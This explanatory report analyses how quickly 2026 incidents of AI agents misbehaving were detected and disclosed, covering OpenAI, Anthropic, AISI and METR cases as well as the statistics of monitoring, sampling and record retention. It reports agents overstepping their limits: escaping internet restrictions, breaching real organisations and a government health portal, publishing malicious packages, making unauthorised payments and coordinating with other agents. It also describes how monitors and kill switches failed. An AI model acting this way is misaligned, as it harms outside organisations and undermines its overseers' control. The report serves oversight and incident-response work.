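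p × H > C

If ignoring a real alert would do 1,000 times as much harm as pausing, staff should pause whenever an alert has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. Pausing every time would be justified even if 99 in 100 alerts were false.

That many pauses would pressure staff to dismiss alerts quickly or raise the monitor's threshold. Thirty minutes is also very little time for a difficult case, since Wijk and colleagues called their answers preliminary after six days on site. OpenAI could check whether the rule is working by adding staged alerts and having other people review a random sample of dismissed alerts.

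The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can stop or restart a run. These rules address the failure to connect the signals in May, June and July more directly than a better monitor would. Under the 30-minute rule, staff who received the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have had until 12:33 to show that it was false, five hours before responders began stopping the evaluation.

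The 20 September incident mentioned at the start was a real test of the new arrangements, which OpenAI had announced less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI had given an agent in a training run a task that involved searching an offline copy of the web. The agent got around restrictions on internet access and asked a public chatbot for help finding the answer.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically, though OpenAI had expected it to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says OpenAI explained that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

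| Event | Time until an alert | Time from the alert until OpenAI acted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator control of an internal service, 26 June | almost 9 days | the same day, but evaluations resumed two days later |
| Agents breach Hugging Face, 11 July | about 8 days, from an alert about other activity | about 5.5 hours |
| Agent reaches a public chatbot, 20 September | within 15 minutes | just over 2.5 hours |

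Detection was much faster in September than in July, although the incidents were very different. In September, one agent misbehaved within a single run that the monitor was already reading, while the July attack involved hundreds of agents and several companies. The response improved much less. If the September alert belonged to the most severe category, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false. They took about five times as long.

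TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the problem as a failed kill switch. The staff's confusion also mattered, because they could have stopped the run by hand at any point. People who expect an automatic shutdown may take its absence to mean the alert is not serious. Regular drills in which the automatic shutdown is made to fail would show whether staff know they still have to act.

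OpenAI then went much further than it had in early July. This time, staff treated an agent getting around a restriction as a reason to question the model as well as the network. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though its training system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its systems.

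OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to conduct, had relied on two assumptions. The first, that the model could not reach the live internet, proved false. The second was that monitoring would detect successful attempts, which it did. That assumption does not cover failed attempts. Before the agent found a way out, a barrier had blocked its request to contact the chatbot directly. OpenAI's description, as Business Standard relays it, does not include whether the blocked request would have produced an alert if the agent had given up there.

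## Breaches found weeks or months later by searching old records

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts for similar events, and OpenAI started a much wider search of its records. Both found breaches that nobody had noticed at the time.

### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the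 incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

The models were doing hacking exercises supplied by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Anthropic found no sign that a model had deliberately tried to escape or had a goal of its own, so these incidents are evidence about detection and not examples of escape attempts.

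The transcripts contained the evidence from the start. In four of the six runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and then continued. The earliest incident went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but once Anthropic looked, it found all three in about a day, so almost all of the delay was time when nobody was searching. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the tests as they ran or reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

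In one of the incidents, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. The removal did not reveal that an AI model under test had written the package. Anthropic established that in July from its own transcripts.

Searching old records for a known problem is much easier than watching for anything suspicious. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that logs of hacking tests are full of activity that looks like an attack, because attacking is the task. Most existing monitoring tools flag this activity. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If a monitor wrongly flagged 30% of harmless runs, as in the earlier hacking test example, reviewers would have to find those six among about 42,300 false alarms. Anthropic avoided this by looking for evidence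 that a model had reached the internet when it should not have been able to.

This narrower question is suited to finding successful breaches. An agent that tried to reach the internet and failed would leave no evidence of having reached it, so the search could easily miss the attempt. The three incidents are therefore weak evidence of how many failed attempts the 141,006 runs contained.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had not reported in July. A one-day search can find the clearest cases, but a company shouldn't treat its first total as final.

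### One contractor, several customers

OpenAI and Meta had also used Irregular's tests. The Record reports that both companies, like Anthropic, said their models had reached the public internet during the tests and blamed a configuration fault for the attacks on outside networks that followed. Irregular says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's 30 July disclosure, which came from a single test scenario. It did not give the total number of incidents.

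Irregular says the problem was also hard to see because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. A reviewer who skimmed the beginning of a transcript would usually have found nothing wrong. Irregular adds that customers typically expect results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read the transcripts.

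Testing with several customers did not help either, because they all relied on the same mistaken belief about the test environment. The companies shared a blind spot, like the reviewers described earlier. The others learned what to look for from Anthropic's disclosure.

In the October case mentioned at the start, which involved Google's Gemini, the target noticed first. But that target was Epoch AI, which studies AI, and most targets are less likely to suspect an AI agent.

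### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's wider search

On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using government emails and messages released in parliament on 23 November.

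OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. The breach was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) appeared.

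OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The inquiry also heard that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

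Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The timeline that Information Age compiled from the released documents mentions this attempt only as the lead-up to the successful one. If the agent had given up at that point, OpenAI would have had no breach to report, and the attempt might still be unknown outside the company, or even inside it.

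The Medicare case is one of many. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's public disclosure page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It had added four that week, all from June, and had discovered three of them only in August or September. In one, a model used somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet to make an unauthorised payment on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September, 67 to 96 days later.

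In another of the June cases, an agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and had questioned several times in its reasoning whether this was ethical. A second AI model, used to grade the answers, had already assessed the agent's work but did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. A company that counted every graded run as monitored would overestimate its coverage.

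The public can also learn of an incident late because a company keeps it quiet. From mid-May, OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding. Outside researchers documented the activity, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it only after a Reuters story in September, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared.

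The table compares the delays in the cases with the fullest timelines. It uses Australian dates for Medicare and includes a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for contrast.

| | Claude models in Irregular's tests | OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | AISI's test agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | April | 19 June | 25 July |
| Who noticed | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
| How | search of old transcripts | search of old runs | security alert |
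| From act to discovery | about 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | at most 54 days | 3 days |
| From discovery to telling those affected | 3 days | at least 29 days | within 7 days |
| From discovery to the public | 6 days | about 6 weeks | 7 days |

Anthropic took longer to discover its earliest breach than OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, but it told the affected organisations much sooner after discovery. Delays in notification matter because an organisation cannot fix a vulnerability it doesn't know about.

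### What AISI learned by reviewing all 122 runs

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking ability, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. Axios reported the findings on 4 August in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

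The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project by using false identities to win approval. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents had not escaped from anything. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

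Reviewing everything gave AISI a denominator. It could divide the affected runs by all the runs of each model, as the next table does.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had read only a random sample of 12 of the 122 runs, the sample would have had a 66% chance of including at least one affected run, enough to show that something was wrong. But it would have had only a 10% chance of including the single affected run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and without that run AISI might have concluded that the problem was confined to one model.

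Sampling is even worse at revealing connections between runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. A reviewer has to read both the run that left the message and a run that used it to see this connection. A sample of 12 has less than a 1% chance of including any particular pair.

The full review also gives a rough catch rate for AISI's monitoring. Staff traced the alert to one run, then found nine more affected runs by reading the rest. The monitoring had therefore caught about 1 in 10, although stopping the tests ended its chance to catch the others. AISI says general security monitoring detected the activity, and that a system built to watch these tests as they ran could have flagged it sooner.

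AISI's count of 19 includes failed attempts, among them the most serious actions. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. This is one reason AISI's rate, 10 in 122, is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, 6 in 141,006. The two organisations also used different tests.

Even a full review can miss affected runs if the reviewers don't recognise them. If they recognised 80% of the affected runs and found 10, the true number would be about 12 or 13. Even an exact count would describe only those 122 runs. Treating the Mythos 5 runs as a sample gives a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%, which is too narrow because the agents influenced one another.

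AISI's rates would be badly misleading if applied to ordinary use, where 10 in 122 would mean about 820,000 transcripts with unsanctioned actions in every 10 million. The rates come from tests in which AISI asked the models to hack, gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents took unsanctioned actions in some properly specified runs too. AISI cautions that it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

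The rates could also be too low for other settings. AISI's agents had a few days and a single task, while a company's internal agents may work for longer and with more access. Estimating a rate for those agents requires reviewing their transcripts.

### METR's collection of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR started the collection for its Frontier Risk Report and adds new cases as it finds them. The cases come from the following sources.

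| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in METR's assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR found the first 18 cases in a quick review of its own test results. It had counted more than 100 solutions as cheating and kept only those that seemed most interesting. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search company documents and included every incident with enough detail. The companies had noticed those incidents earlier, and their documents often give very little detail. METR graded each case by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived, so readers can't tell from the collection what share of cases were noticed by monitors, employees or outside victims.

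The public cases also can't be used to tell which company's models behave worst. Anthropic's documents contain seven times as many cases as OpenAI's, but Anthropic may have described more of what it found. A company that published nothing would contribute no cases.

METR observes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it. This is good evidence that many incidents go unnoticed because nobody is looking, but weak evidence that routine monitoring would catch most incidents, because an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would probably not be in the collection. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

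### Why the count is a minimum and the lags are too short

The public record includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so the true number is at least as high as the known number. Disclosure can also favour new kinds of incident. In the wiki case, OpenAI saw less reason to publish an incident that resembled earlier ones. Public cases may therefore cover the types of misbehaviour fairly well but be a poor guide to how common each type is.

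Known lags are also biased toward short ones. Suppose that ten breaches happen on the same day and that people will notice them after 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190 days. The true average lag is 100 days. On day 100, people know about only the five breaches with lags of 10 to 90 days, so they calculate an average of 50 days. The other five are missing because their lags are longer than 100 days. The average will rise as people notice them, even though nobody has become slower at noticing. Breaches that nobody ever notices are never included in the average.

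The same bias affects a ledger of public incidents kept by the security company Manifold Security. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger held 59 incidents by 30 October, with a median of 70 days between the first act and disclosure. The incidents run up to September 2026. An incident from that month could be in the ledger only if it was disclosed within about 60 days, while one from the previous autumn could have taken a year to be disclosed. The median for all incidents, including those still unknown, is therefore probably longer than 70 days.

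A wider search also makes past misbehaviour look more common. In an invented example, a company's agents commit 20 breaches a month from January to June, or 120 in total. The company then searches its records three times. Each search covers all the records from the previous one and finds the earlier cases again.

| Search | Share of breaches in the records it covers | Share of those that it finds | Total known breaches |
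|---|---|---|---|
| July: hacking tests | 10% | 50% | 6 |
| September: all tests | 50% | 60% | 36 |
| November: all tests and training runs | 100% | 80% | 96 |

The known total rises sixteenfold in four months, although every count covers the same agent behaviour from January to June. In November, 24 breaches remain unknown. A rival company with the same breaches that had searched only once would still report 6 and might look far safer.

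OpenAI's figures have grown in a similar way. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on a batch published on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting such incidents inside the company. A month later the disclosure page listed 19. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against the company refers to 80 incidents. None of these numbers is a rate, and they count different things, because an incident can affect several organisations and several incidents can target the same organisation.

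The known cases are concentrated in May and June. OpenAI's agents may have misbehaved more in those months, or OpenAI may have searched the records from those months more closely because they led up to the Hugging Face attack. To find out which, a company would have to apply the same search to every month and compare the number of breaches found per run. It could also plant staged attacks among the old transcripts to measure what share the search finds. If the search found 60% of the staged attacks and 36 real breaches, the company could estimate that the records contained about 60 real breaches, as long as the staged attacks were as hard to find as the real ones.

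### What companies have to keep

These searches were possible only because the companies had kept the transcripts. Anthropic's review of 23 July found incidents from April. If Anthropic had kept its records for only 90 days, it would have lost everything from before 24 April. If OpenAI had kept its records for only 60 days, it would have documented the Medicare breach less than a week before the transcript was deleted, and it would have lost the transcript of the wallet payment before discovering the payment. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so it needs records that are at least nine months old.

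Known delays between a breach and its discovery understate how long discovery can take, so a company that bases its retention period on them will delete the records it needs to find the breaches that take longest to discover. It will then find no old breaches and may conclude that there were none.

Keeping all records takes a lot of storage. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the data under review totalled roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and that OpenAI expected the review to take months. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $1 million a month. A company could reduce the cost by keeping every agent's actions and reasoning but discarding bulky files that it could recreate. Transcripts of customers' conversations raise privacy problems that test and training runs mostly avoid,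 so companies have good reason to set different retention periods for the two.

Investigators need more than the transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and provide them to investigators on request. In the Irregular cases, a reader had to know which targets belonged to the exercise and whether the environment was connected to the internet to tell a permitted attack from a real one. A company therefore has to keep each run's original instructions and settings. It also needs network records made outside the agent's environment to check what the agent wrote and show where its requests went.

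When a contractor runs the tests, each side may hold only part of the evidence. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts and other records, so that they don't have to negotiate during an incident. Targets also need to keep their own logs, because an organisation told by a company that its agent got in three months ago can check what the agent did there only if it still has records from that day.

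The Decoder reports that METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, to see whether they behave the same way in similar situations. Companies would therefore have to keep old versions of their models, including unreleased ones. Investigators could then repeat a run many times to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, which they cannot do from a single old transcript.
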